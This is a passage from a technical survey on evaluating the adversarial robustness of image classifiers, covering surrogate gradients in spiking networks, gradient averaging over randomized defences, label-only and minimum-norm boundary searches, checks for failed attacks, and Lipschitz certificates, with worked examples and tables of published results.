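Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, measured how large these differences can be. They adversarially trained a spiking network with 90% of its connections removed. It classified 87.4% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. They then attacked it with FGSM at 8/255, using 19 different backward passes.

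| Derivative in the backward pass | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|
| Identity in every layer | 85.78% |
| Triangle, half-width 0.25 | 81.28% |
| Triangle, half-width 0.5 | 44.18% |
| Triangle, half-width 1 (used in training) | 38.79% |
| Triangle, half-width 2 | 54.49% |
| Triangle, half-width 3 | 67.60% |
| Best single choice, an exponential curve | 34.29% |
| All 19, counting any success | 27.8% |

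The identity worked very well for a single preprocessing step but was nearly useless when it replaced every spiking layer. Triangular surrogates that were too narrow or too wide also failed. The surrogate from training was a reasonable choice, but combining all 19 surrogates lowered accuracy by another 11 points. Adding a stronger multi-step attack reduced accuracy to 8.8%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, choose a separate width for each neuron, time step and image. A narrow surrogate is a closer match to the real step, but its gradient vanishes for neurons far from the threshold. They measure this with the share of the surrogate's total area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron's potential does. A share near 1 means that almost no gradient remains. For a surrogate with sharpness α, they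 set

α = ω / (average distance from the threshold)

where ω controls how much vanishing the attacker accepts, and they update the average during the attack. For the arctangent surrogate, keeping the expected share below 0.87 makes ω about 3.1. A neuron that usually stays 0.1 from the threshold gets a sharpness of 31, and one that stays 1 away gets 3.1. At that distance of 1, the second neuron's gradient is about ten times as large as it would be with a sharpness of 31.

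Attacks using the training surrogate succeeded about 75% of the time against an adversarially trained spiking network on CIFAR-10. Tuning a single sharpness for the whole network raised the success rate to 84%, and adapting it for each neuron raised it to 88%. The last two figures also use an improved version of PGD, which made no difference with the training surrogate. For a network of parallel spiking neurons, a newer type that doesn't reset after each spike, the rate rose from 79% to almost 99%.

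Wang and colleagues also found that two earlier gradient methods did worse than the plain training surrogate, contrary to the papers that introduced them. Those papers had compared the methods over only ten steps, which favors methods that make fast early progress. Even the new attack was still finding a few more adversarial examples after 1,000 steps. The number of steps also matters for adversarial training, which for spiking networks usually uses attacks of only five to ten steps with the training surrogate. They conclude that these attacks are far too weak, the same fault that undermined adversarial training with thermometer encoding.

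Some training methods use a backward pass that is unhelpful for attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) examines networks that learn with random feedback matrices. Attacks that reuse this feedback can fail, so the paper proposes computing the gradient through a separate surrogate network.

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) attributes the apparent robustness of some undefended spiking networks to sparse input gradients, and checks the gradients' size to rule out masking. That check is not enough, because a gradient of normal size can still point the wrong way. The paper also lists the arctangent surrogate among the causes of the sparsity, and an attacker can replace that surrogate.

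Two recent defences keep membrane potentials away from the threshold. *MPD-SGR* (2025) reduces the share of potentials in the region where the surrogate gradient is available, and *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats neurons near the threshold as the main weakness. This could bring real robustness, since a potential farther from the threshold needs a larger change to flip the neuron's output. It also shrinks the surrogate gradient, which would weaken an attack even if the decision boundary didn't move. An attack that widens its surrogate to match the new potentials would recover much of the lost gradient without reducing any real robustness.

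## Averaging gradients over a network's randomness

In awake monkeys, the number of spikes a visual neuron fires changes each time the same image appears, with a variance about equal to the mean. Brain-inspired layers often copy this variability by adding noise to activations, picking winners at random, or dropping weak units at random, and many keep the randomness on at test time.

An attacker who computes one gradient of a randomized network uses only one draw of the noise. The next prediction uses a different draw, with a slightly different decision boundary. If the noise is strong, a single gradient may differ greatly from the direction that raises the loss on most draws.

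Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single gradient with an average over n draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f(x, θ), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(x, θᵢ), y)

Here θᵢ is the i-th draw of the network's random numbers, f(x, θ) is the output for a given draw, y is the correct class and E is the average over all draws. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against the randomized defences in their 2018 study.

### How many draws to use

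*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) notes that the covariance of a gradient averaged over n draws falls in proportion to 1/n. The typical error therefore falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

Suppose the noise in a single gradient is R times as long as the true average gradient. In an input space with thousands of dimensions, the noise is nearly perpendicular to the true average, so the average of n sampled gradients has a cosine similarity of about 1/√(1 + R²/n) with the true average.

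| Draws | Similarity if R = 2 | Similarity if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 0.996 | 0.91 |

Reaching a similarity of 0.9 takes about 17 draws in the first case and 426 in the second. An attack can succeed with fewer draws because PGD draws new noise at every step and some of the errors cancel. For a fixed computing budget, both more draws per step and more steps are worth trying.

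### Average loss or average output

The EOT formula averages the loss over draws. This suits a model that classifies from a single draw. Other models run several draws and average the outputs, and the matching gradient averages the outputs first:

∇ₓ L((1/n) · Σᵢ f(x, θᵢ), y)

Däubener and Fischer point out that the two gradients agree if the loss is linear in the outputs, such as the difference between the true class's logit and that of a fixed wrong class. For cross-entropy they generally differ. Suppose the true class's logit leads by 6 on half of the draws and trails by 2 on the other half. The average lead is 2, so a model that averages its logits is correct. The gradient of the average loss gives the trailing draws about 350 times as much weight as the leading ones, so the attack mostly targets draws that are already wrong. The gradient of the average output weights all the draws equally,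 which is what the attacker needs to push the average lead below zero.

The average output is also the better match for a model that takes a majority vote. A vote counts only the winning class of each draw, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The average of the softmax probabilities is a smooth substitute for the share of votes.

Voting can also undo any robustness gained from the noise. CleverHans' *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that outputs only whether a number is positive or negative. Noise makes its outputs vary, but a majority vote over many draws restores the original classifier and its original robustness.

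### Random choices that depend on the input

Averaging gradients gives the gradient of the average only if the input doesn't affect the odds of each draw. Noise added to an activation is easier to handle than a random choice between units. Even if the noise's size depends on the activation, the software can draw a standard random number first and then scale it.

Suppose two units each have an activation of 1, and their outgoing weights are 1 and 5. The layer picks one winner at random, with softmax probabilities, so each unit wins half the time and the average score is 3. Averaging the gradients of many draws gives (0.5, 2.5). The true gradient of the average score is (−0.5, 3.5), because raising the first activation makes the first unit win more often, and that unit contributes less to the score than the second. The first component of the averaged gradient therefore has the wrong sign, however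 many draws the attacker uses.

Stochastic activation pruning, one of the nine defences in the 2018 study, makes this kind of choice by keeping activations at random, favouring large ones, and dividing each one it keeps by its probability of being kept. Athalye and colleagues reported breaking it. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) found that the attacked version had left out the averaging of outputs over many passes. With averaging over 100 passes restored, the attack produced a chosen wrong class less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps.

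Images made on the original, unpruned network did better, at 70%. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the pruning in the forward pass and left it out of the backward pass, a form of BPDA. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.1% at a max-norm limit of 0.031. The division keeps each activation's average unchanged, so the unpruned network approximates the average network well. Its gradient also contains no sampling noise.

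### VOneNet

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) introduced VOneNet, the best-known network with simulated neural noise. VOneNet replaces the first block of a standard image classifier with a model of the primary visual cortex, V1. The model's fixed filters respond to striped patterns, with orientations and sizes that follow measurements from primates. After a nonlinear step, each unit gets independent Gaussian noise with a variance equal to its activation. The average response is scaled to 0.324 spikes, to match real neurons over a 25-millisecond window. At that level, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the response.

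The attack used PGD and averaged gradients over 10 random draws at every step. On ImageNet, the V1 block raised a 50-layer residual network's accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 51.1%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 75.6% to 71.7%. An adversarially trained network scored 52.3% under attack and 62.4% on unmodified images. But the attacks were very weak, with max-norm limits of 1/1020 and 1/255, or a quarter of a brightness step and one full step.

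Most of the gain depends on noise. Without it, accuracy under attack dropped by 30.6 points to about 20.5%, four points above the standard network. Adding the same noise to a standard network's first block gave less than half of the full gain, so the filters also matter in combination with the noise.

Dapello and colleagues also trained with noise and then switched it off for the attack and the test, and more than half of the gain remained. Noisy gradients cannot explain that part, since the tested network was deterministic. Other forms of masking could explain it. NormOut was also random only in training, and its apparent robustness vanished under the Square attack.

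Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the V1 block on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, eight times the largest used in the original study. They put the block in front of a small convolutional network and again averaged 10 gradients per PGD step. They also used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models.

| Network | Unmodified | PGD | AutoAttack |
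|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters, neural noise | 58.66% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| V1 filters, no noise | 64.42% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Random filters, neural noise | 68.26% | 0.07% | 11.26% |
| Wavelet filters, uniform noise | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Adversarial training | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

The filters and the noise each achieve little alone, and combining them leaves accuracy at about chance. The wavelet filters, a standard mathematical transform with no biological tuning, do better with plain Gaussian noise. Their 24.84% accuracy was also measured with 10 draws per step, so more draws might lower it.

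AutoAttack was weaker than ordinary PGD against all three noisy networks. The V1 network would rank slightly above adversarial training if tested only with AutoAttack, but it scores 22 points below under PGD. One possible cause is that AutoAttack's version of PGD adjusts its step size according to whether the loss has improved, and noise can make a useless step look like an improvement.

### Stochastic winner-take-all networks

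*Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose layers are divided into blocks of two or four units. In each block, the network draws one winner at random, with softmax probabilities, and sets the other units to zero. The full design also drops connections at random and averages the logits of five draws to make a prediction.

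On CIFAR-10, one such network classified 86.9% of unmodified images correctly and kept 81.4% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD with a limit of 0.031, compared with 7.0% for the ReLU version. On handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 8.2% with ReLUs, 30.2% when the strongest unit always won, and 90.0% with random winners.

The paper used PGD, two Carlini-Wagner-style attacks and a test on random images, and doesn't mention averaging gradients over random draws. It reports that the logits barely move as PGD proceeds and concludes that the attacker is "completely obstructed from successfully exploiting gradient information", which is close to a definition of gradient masking. It also reports larger distances to the decision boundary, but it measured them with a method that also follows gradients.

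A follow-up, *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* by Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), added adversarial training and did use EOT. Its largest network kept 82.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.88% for the best earlier method in its comparison. When each gradient was averaged over 20 draws, accuracy was 82.55% under the cross-entropy attack and 79.00% under the difference-of-logits-ratio attack.

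Twenty draws may be far too few for a deep network that makes a random choice in every block. More draws would not restore the missing part of the gradient, because the winners' probabilities depend on the input and neither paper describes a correction for this. Adversarial training would have the same weakness if its attack used poor gradients, as happened with k-WTA.

No independent re-test of these networks seems to have appeared. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022), a tutorial, repeats the AutoAttack figures but labels them "Ours", suggesting that it isn't an independent source. A re-test could replace the random choices with the winners' probabilities in the backward pass, or estimate gradients from averaged scores. Until someone tries this, 79% is only a weak upper bound on the networks' accuracy under attack.

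### A random ensemble that defeats AutoAttack

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) tested AutoAttack by building networks that look robust. They put a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and adversarially trained the front end very slowly, for at most one pass through the data. The front end is differentiable and barely changes the image, yet it masks the gradient. They then combined three such networks into an ensemble that picks one at random for each query.

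The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 18-layer residual networks. In the last column, the backward pass treats the front end as the identity.

| Network | PGD | Square | PGD with identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three with front ends, random choice | 89% | 74% | 3% |
| Three without front ends, random choice | 2% | 76% | not needed |

The front end stops PGD, and the random choice of network stops Square because Square compares scores that may come from different networks. Together they stop most of AutoAttack. When Boytsov and colleagues used classifiers that already had some adversarial training, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, including Square, but adversarial images made on the classifiers without their front ends reduced accuracy to 18.2%.

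EOT did not help, mainly because each front end masked its own network's gradient. Averaging over all three networks exactly would not have removed that masking. Averaging works well when the gradients are useful. Boytsov and colleagues made another random ensemble from three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no front ends. Plain PGD left it with 64% accuracy, while AutoAttack with averaging left it with 29%, about the same as the networks' average accuracy when PGD attacked each one separately.

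AutoAttack's standard version doesn't average gradients over random draws. If it detects randomness, it prints an easily missed warning suggesting the version for randomized models. That version averages 20 gradients per step, but all its attacks rely on gradients, so it has no check for gradient masking. RobustBench, the public ranking based on AutoAttack, doesn't accept randomized models.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

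A 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines noise with another source of gradient masking. It gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and makes a prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by subtracting each layer's highest score, then subtracting each class's highest score across the layers, and using the third-highest remaining score for each class.

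In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked it at 8/255, adding one technique at a time. The figures are for 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
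| + further steps on the real defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| + restarts | 3.5% | 0.3% |

The paper reports final results of 4% and 1%. EOT accounts for only five points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100, though its share might differ if it came earlier in the sequence. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average accounted for far more, as did the restarts.

The defence had seemed credible partly because unlimited attacks on it produced recognizable pictures, for example with cat-like features when the target class was "cat". Attacks on SoftHebb and on sparse coding networks also produced recognizable digits. Given Zhang and colleagues' result, such pictures are weaker evidence of robustness than they might seem.

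### How noise can bring real robustness

Noise in training can move the decision boundary. Later layers have to give the right answer despite random changes in their input, and what they learn persists when the noise is off. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) found that using noise only during training improved a speech-recognition network's accuracy under attack, and that keeping the noise on at test time improved accuracy further.

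Noise at test time can also hide a small adversarial change. Dapello, Feather and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish a noisy layer's responses to an original image from its responses to attacked versions. The responses overlapped when the attack was weak and separated as it grew stronger. More noise hid larger changes but also blurred the differences between classes, so accuracy under attack peaked at a moderate noise level.

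The protection is limited because an attacker can shift many units together. VOneNet's noisy layer has about 1.6 million units. If an attack shifts each one by 0.001 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, the shift is undetectable in any single unit. But when a later layer adds up all the units, independent noise largely cancels, and the combined shift is about 2.2 standard deviations of the summed noise. This fits VOneNet's results, which show large gains at tiny perturbation limits and almost none at 8/255.

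Däubener and Fischer describe another source of protection. The attacker prepares the image with one set of random draws and the model classifies it with another, so the attack never points exactly along the shortest path to the boundary in use. For a linear classifier, the distance to that boundary in the attack's direction is the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between the attack and the shortest path. At 60 degrees, the attack has to go twice as far. Averaging over more draws reduces the angle, but not to zero as long as the model's own draws vary.

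This protection weakens if the attacker can try again. An image that fools the model on 20% of draws has an 89% chance of fooling it at least once in ten independent tries. A random model's robust accuracy therefore means little unless the number of allowed tries is also reported.

### Checking that the average has converged

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that most of the robustness of networks with injected noise often comes from obfuscated gradients, and that passing the usual checklist for gradient masking doesn't rule this out. VOneNet's designers relied on two such checks, showing that accuracy fell with larger perturbation limits and with more attack steps.

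A more direct check is to compute two independent averages at the same input, each with n draws, and measure their cosine similarity. Under the earlier assumptions, the square root of this similarity estimates each average's similarity to the true average. If two 20-draw averages have a similarity of 0.17, each has a similarity of only about 0.41 to the true average, and the attack needs more draws. This check detects only sampling error, so two averages can agree perfectly even if both omit the input's effect on the winners' odds.

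The evaluator should also double the number of draws until robust accuracy stops falling, and score the final images on fresh draws. If the loss surface is still jagged, averaging over noisy copies of the input as well may help. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* analyses this combination.

Freezing the random numbers in both the attack and the model separates noise from other causes of a failed attack. If PGD then succeeds easily, noise was the obstacle and more averaging should help. If PGD still fails, the network may be robust, or something else may be masking its gradients. When Zhang and colleagues froze the randomness in "Ensemble everything everywhere", the loss surface became much smoother but still had a large dip that could trap an attack.

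They also tested the attack from the defence's own evaluation by retraining the network's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the inputs.

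## Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

An input's distance to the decision boundary depends only on the labels the network gives to nearby inputs, so rescaling the scores can't change it. The attacks in the previous sections mostly test whether this distance exceeds one chosen limit, but if we measure the distance itself, we can tell whether it exceeds any limit.

Any misclassified input that an attack finds puts an upper bound on the distance, because the boundary can't be farther away than that input. An attack can't rule out a closer misclassified input, so a lower bound requires a proof.

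### Searching with labels alone

The simplest method is bisection. It starts with the line segment between a correctly classified input and another input that gets a different label. Each round queries the model at the segment's midpoint and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. Ten rounds narrow the boundary's position to about a thousandth of the original segment's length.

With the classifier s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, a search from (2, 1) towards (0, 1) finds the boundary at a distance of 1.67. It would find the same distance if the model output tanh(20s), even though the computed gradient at (2, 1) would then be zero. But the shortest distance to the boundary is 1, because the search line runs at an angle to the shortest route. This error is much larger in high dimensions. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the distance to the boundary along a random line is typically more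 than 50 times the shortest distance.

The Boundary attack, the random walk along the boundary described earlier, searches beyond a single line. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced it in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Each step has two parts. The attack first moves the image sideways, without changing its distance from the original. If the network still misclassifies the image, the attack then moves it slightly closer to the original. The search ends when the moves toward the original become tiny.

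If the decision boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the attack's sideways steps, about half of those steps should leave the image misclassified. When far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps. It used about 1.2 million queries per image on a 50-layer ImageNet network.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) reduced this cost in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, which also learns from the random steps that fail. Each round has three stages:

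1. Bisect between the current misclassified image and the original to reach the boundary.
2. Query many tiny random displacements from that point and average them, with a plus sign if the network misclassifies the result and a minus sign if it doesn't. The average points roughly straight across the boundary.
3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the network misclassifies the image. The first step tried is the current distance divided by the square root of the round number.

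In the two-input example, suppose the first bisection gives 1.67 and the estimated directions are exact. The next two bisections then give 1.12 and 1.04, close to the true distance of 1.

Chen and colleagues' convergence proof assumes a smooth score. In a k-WTA network, labels may flip back and forth over short distances, so a direction estimated from tiny displacements can be useless for a longer move. Randomness at test time is a problem for bisection, which relies on an image getting the same label every time.

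*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) made label-only searches more efficient by combining random directions with directions from substitute networks.

### When the search stops too early

An unfinished search looks like robustness. Chen and colleagues measured these median Euclidean distances on a single undefended CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
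|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

If an evaluator ran the Boundary attack with 5,000 queries on a new network and 20,000 on an old one, the measured distance could be nearly nine times as large for the new network, even if the two were identical. This kind of error may partly explain the large label-only distance for the quantized sparse coding front end.

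### Minimum-norm gradient attacks

Gradient attacks can also search for the smallest successful change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced one of these attacks in *DeepFool*. It treats the network as linear around the current image and, for each wrong class, estimates the distance to the boundary as

|f_wrong − f_true| / ‖∇f_wrong − ∇f_true‖₂

where f is the network's output for a class. It then moves that far towards the nearest class and repeats if the label hasn't changed. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that this does not guarantee the smallest change.

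DeepFool's estimate is exact for the linear two-input score s, where it is 5/5 = 1. But if s is the gap between two logits and DeepFool uses the softmax probabilities instead, the estimate becomes 14.8, because the gap between the probabilities, tanh(s/2), is 0.987 at (2, 1) and its gradient has a length of only 0.066. DeepFool then moves in the right direction but lands far beyond the boundary, and it stops there because the label has changed. Bisecting back towards the original input would recover the correct distance of 1.

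The Carlini–Wagner attack balances success against size. Tramèr and colleagues write its objective as

maximize L(x′, y) − λ · ‖x′ − x‖

where L rewards misclassification and λ sets the penalty for a larger change. The attack runs a binary search over λ to find the smallest change that works. If the gradient of L is zero at the original image, nothing pushes the image towards the boundary, whatever the value of λ.

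*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that avoids the search over λ. The attack lowers its limit on the perturbation's size when the network misclassifies the image and raises it when it doesn't. Within that limit, it follows the gradient of the logit difference, scaled to a fixed length. Until it first succeeds, it sets the limit with a first-order estimate like DeepFool's. A shrunken gradient can make this first limit much too large, but the attack can correct it later if the gradient's direction is useful.

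| Method | Information used | What can make the distance too large |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Labels | A badly chosen line |
| Boundary attack, HopSkipJump | Labels | Too few queries, random labels, a jagged boundary |
| DeepFool | Outputs and gradients | Saturation, zero or misdirected gradients |
| Carlini–Wagner | Gradients | Vanishing or misdirected gradients |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | Logits and gradients, mainly their direction | Zero or misdirected gradients |

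Masked gradients can mislead only the last three methods, but label-only attacks are not necessarily more accurate on ordinary networks. In Brendel and colleagues' tests, the Boundary attack found a larger median distance than Carlini–Wagner on handwritten digits (1.68 versus 1.31) and a slightly smaller one on CIFAR-10 (0.13 versus 0.15).

### Ordinary and distilled networks

Defensive distillation demonstrates this directly because it masks gradients by enlarging the logits. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary attack on ordinary and distilled networks, giving it only the predicted labels. They also ran FGSM and looked for the smallest step that succeeded. They reported the median squared change per pixel value, which the table converts to Euclidean distances for pixel values between 0 and 1.

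| Network | FGSM | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 5.74 | 1.68 |
| Digits, distilled | Fails | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | Fails | 0.20 |

On digits, the Boundary attack found adversarial examples for the distilled networks only 8% farther from the original images than for the undistilled networks. On photographs, they were about 50% farther. Brendel and colleagues describe the distances as fairly similar and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness, even though the distilled networks look invulnerable when tested with FGSM alone.

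That conclusion is safer for the digits than for CIFAR-10, where distillation may have moved the boundary somewhat or the search may have stopped farther from the closest point. Even so, the median distance on CIFAR-10 is 0.20, so at least half the photographs have adversarial examples well within 0.5, a common Euclidean limit for this dataset.

### Reading the accuracy curve

A set of boundary distances gives robust accuracy at every perturbation size. Suppose a network misclassifies one of five unperturbed images, and the other four have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Its accuracy is 80% with no perturbation, 40% at a limit of 0.3, 20% at 0.5, and 0% from 0.9 onwards. If an attack fails on an image, the evaluator should record the distance as infinite, because leaving the image out would restrict the median to images that were easy to attack.

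The curve should eventually fall to zero, because a large enough change can turn any image into one from another class. If it levels off above zero and stays there, the attack has failed on the remaining images. A flat stretch in the middle can be real if few images have distances in that range. A curve that reaches zero can still be inaccurate, because an attack can succeed with a far larger change than necessary, as with DeepFool's estimate of 14.8 in the earlier example.

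Curves for different networks can also cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a range of Euclidean limits. Seventeen moved at least five places as the limit changed. A layer that helps at one limit may therefore make no difference, or do harm, at another.

### Detecting a failed attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) proposed six automatic checks in *Indicators of Attack Failure*:

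| Sign of failure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Use BPDA |
| The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 | Average over nearby points |
| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image | Return the best image found |
| The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
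| The result fools a substitute but not the target | Adapt the attack to the target |
| The attack fails even with no size limit | Change the loss |

The third failure is a bug that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image even if an earlier one had succeeded.

For a distilled network, the checks flagged the zero gradients and the failure of the unlimited attack. Taking gradients from the logits reduced accuracy from 95% to 1%. For a k-WTA network, the loss was unstable around all ten images tested, and in 23% of cases PGD had discarded an adversarial example. Averaging over 2,000 nearby points, running more steps and fixing the code reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two checks still flagged some images, suggesting that a better attack would find more adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the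 accuracy of k-WTA networks to almost zero with ten times as many points.

The unlimited attack is useful for detecting an unreliable evaluation, but it doesn't measure how wrong a result at a small limit is. Pintor and colleagues tested six published robust networks with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. The unlimited attack failed on some images for every network, and they judged all six evaluations unreliable.

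One of the six, by Stutz and colleagues, kept 90% accuracy at 8/255, and the unlimited attack failed on all ten images tested. Scionis and colleagues later tested a network that they also credit to Stutz and measured 0% accuracy at the same limit. If it was the same network, the alarm was justified. For another of the six, by Carmon and colleagues, the two attacks left accuracy at 59% and 55% on 100 images. The best evaluation listed in the Fast Minimum-Norm paper was 59.5%, so the small-limit result was about right despite the alarm.

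Passing all six checks isn't proof of robustness, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge, because they detect only known kinds of failure.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) measures gradients instead of distances. It compares networks trained by reinforcement learning with networks trained on labelled answers. The networks trained by reinforcement learning have smaller input gradients, and the gradient's direction is less stable during PGD. Both effects can make gradient-based attacks less successful without moving the decision boundary, so a label-only attack would be a good test of whether these networks are more robust.

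### Combining attacks

Since every attack gives an upper bound, the best estimate for each image is the smallest distance that any attack finds. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *AttackBench* to compare 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, each with up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each attack by how close its accuracy curve came to the curve from all the attacks combined, and no attack reached 100%.

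Different implementations of the same attack can give very different results. On ImageNet with Euclidean distances, one version of AutoAttack's PGD, which used the difference-of-logits ratio by default, scored 95.9%, while another, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2%. An evaluator could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between networks.

Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, choosing them on 17 networks and testing them on 13 others. With the largest budget, the combinations came at least as close to the best curve as AutoAttack did on 12 of the 13 networks for Euclidean distance and on 10 for the max norm. At the usual max-norm limits, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average.

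These scores are relative to the attacks in the pool, all of which use gradients. If a layer misleads all of them, a combination can score almost 100% even though its distances are far too large. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. But combining attacks requires only a distance for each image, so an evaluator can add label-only attacks.

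### Preprocessing and units

Many networks divide pixel values by the training images' standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.03 in the network's input is a change of 0.0075 in the original pixel values, or about two brightness steps. Galloway and colleagues set limits on the divided values in their batch normalization tests, so those limits aren't directly comparable to a limit of 8/255 on the original pixel values.

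Dividing each image by its own standard deviation causes a bigger problem, because the conversion factor differs between images. A pixel change with a Euclidean length of 0.5 grows to about 5 in an image with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only to about 1.7 in one with a standard deviation of 0.3. The evaluator should treat all preprocessing as part of the network and measure distances in the original pixel values.

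Euclidean distance also depends on image size. A distance of 0.56 in a CIFAR-10 photograph corresponds to a typical change of about 2.6 brightness steps per value. The same typical change in a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture gives a distance of about 3.9.

### A fair test of a normalizing layer

To find out whether a normalizing layer moves the boundary, an evaluator could compare networks with and without it as follows:

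1. Train several networks of each kind on the same data until their accuracy on unmodified images is about equal. The baseline should have no normalization, since batch normalization can reduce robustness.
2. Choose images that all the networks classify correctly, and measure every distance in the same norm and in original pixel values.
3. Run a label-only attack and several gradient attacks on every network, with the same budgets. For the normalized networks, also run the gradient attacks with the divisor held constant in the backward pass.
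4. Keep the smallest distance found for each image and network.
5. Compare the medians and the full accuracy curves, then double the budgets to check that they barely change.

Matching the networks' accuracy matters because a network can increase its boundary distance by becoming a worse classifier. A network that gives every image the same label has an infinite boundary distance on the images it classifies correctly. *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* reports larger minimum-norm distances for its Hebbian network without matching accuracy, as that network was about five points less accurate than the standard one.

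Using several attacks can reverse the result for an image. Suppose a gradient attack finds distances of 0.40 with the normalizing layer and 0.25 without it, while a label-only attack finds 0.24 with the layer and 0.27 without it. Under the gradient attack alone, the layer appears to increase the distance by 60%. Keeping the smaller distance for each network gives 0.24 with the layer and 0.25 without it, so the apparent gain disappears.

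## Lipschitz estimates and certificates

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, but a lower bound requires a limit on how fast the model's score can change. The Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region, is such a limit.

### The margin certificate

Suppose a two-class model gives an input a positive score m, and the score has Lipschitz constant L. Moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most L·d, so the new score is at least m − L·d. It stays positive, and the label stays the same, as long as d is less than

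m/L

The ratio m/L is called the certified radius. For the score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 at (2, 1), both m and L are 5, so the certified radius is 1, which is also the true distance. Dividing the score by 1,000 divides both m and L by 1,000, so the radius stays 1.

For tanh(20s), however, the value at (2, 1) is almost exactly 1 and the slope reaches 100 at the boundary, so L is 100 and the certified radius is 1/100. This radius is safe but a hundred times smaller than the true one. The computed gradient at (2, 1) is zero, so an evaluator who used it instead of L would divide by zero and conclude that no change to the input, however large, could alter the label.

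L can also bound the slope only within some distance R of the input. The certified radius is then the smaller of m/L and R.

| Slope used for tanh(20s) | L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Computed gradient at (2, 1) | 0 | Unlimited (wrong) |
| Steepest slope within 0.97 of (2, 1) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Steepest slope anywhere | 100 | 0.01 |

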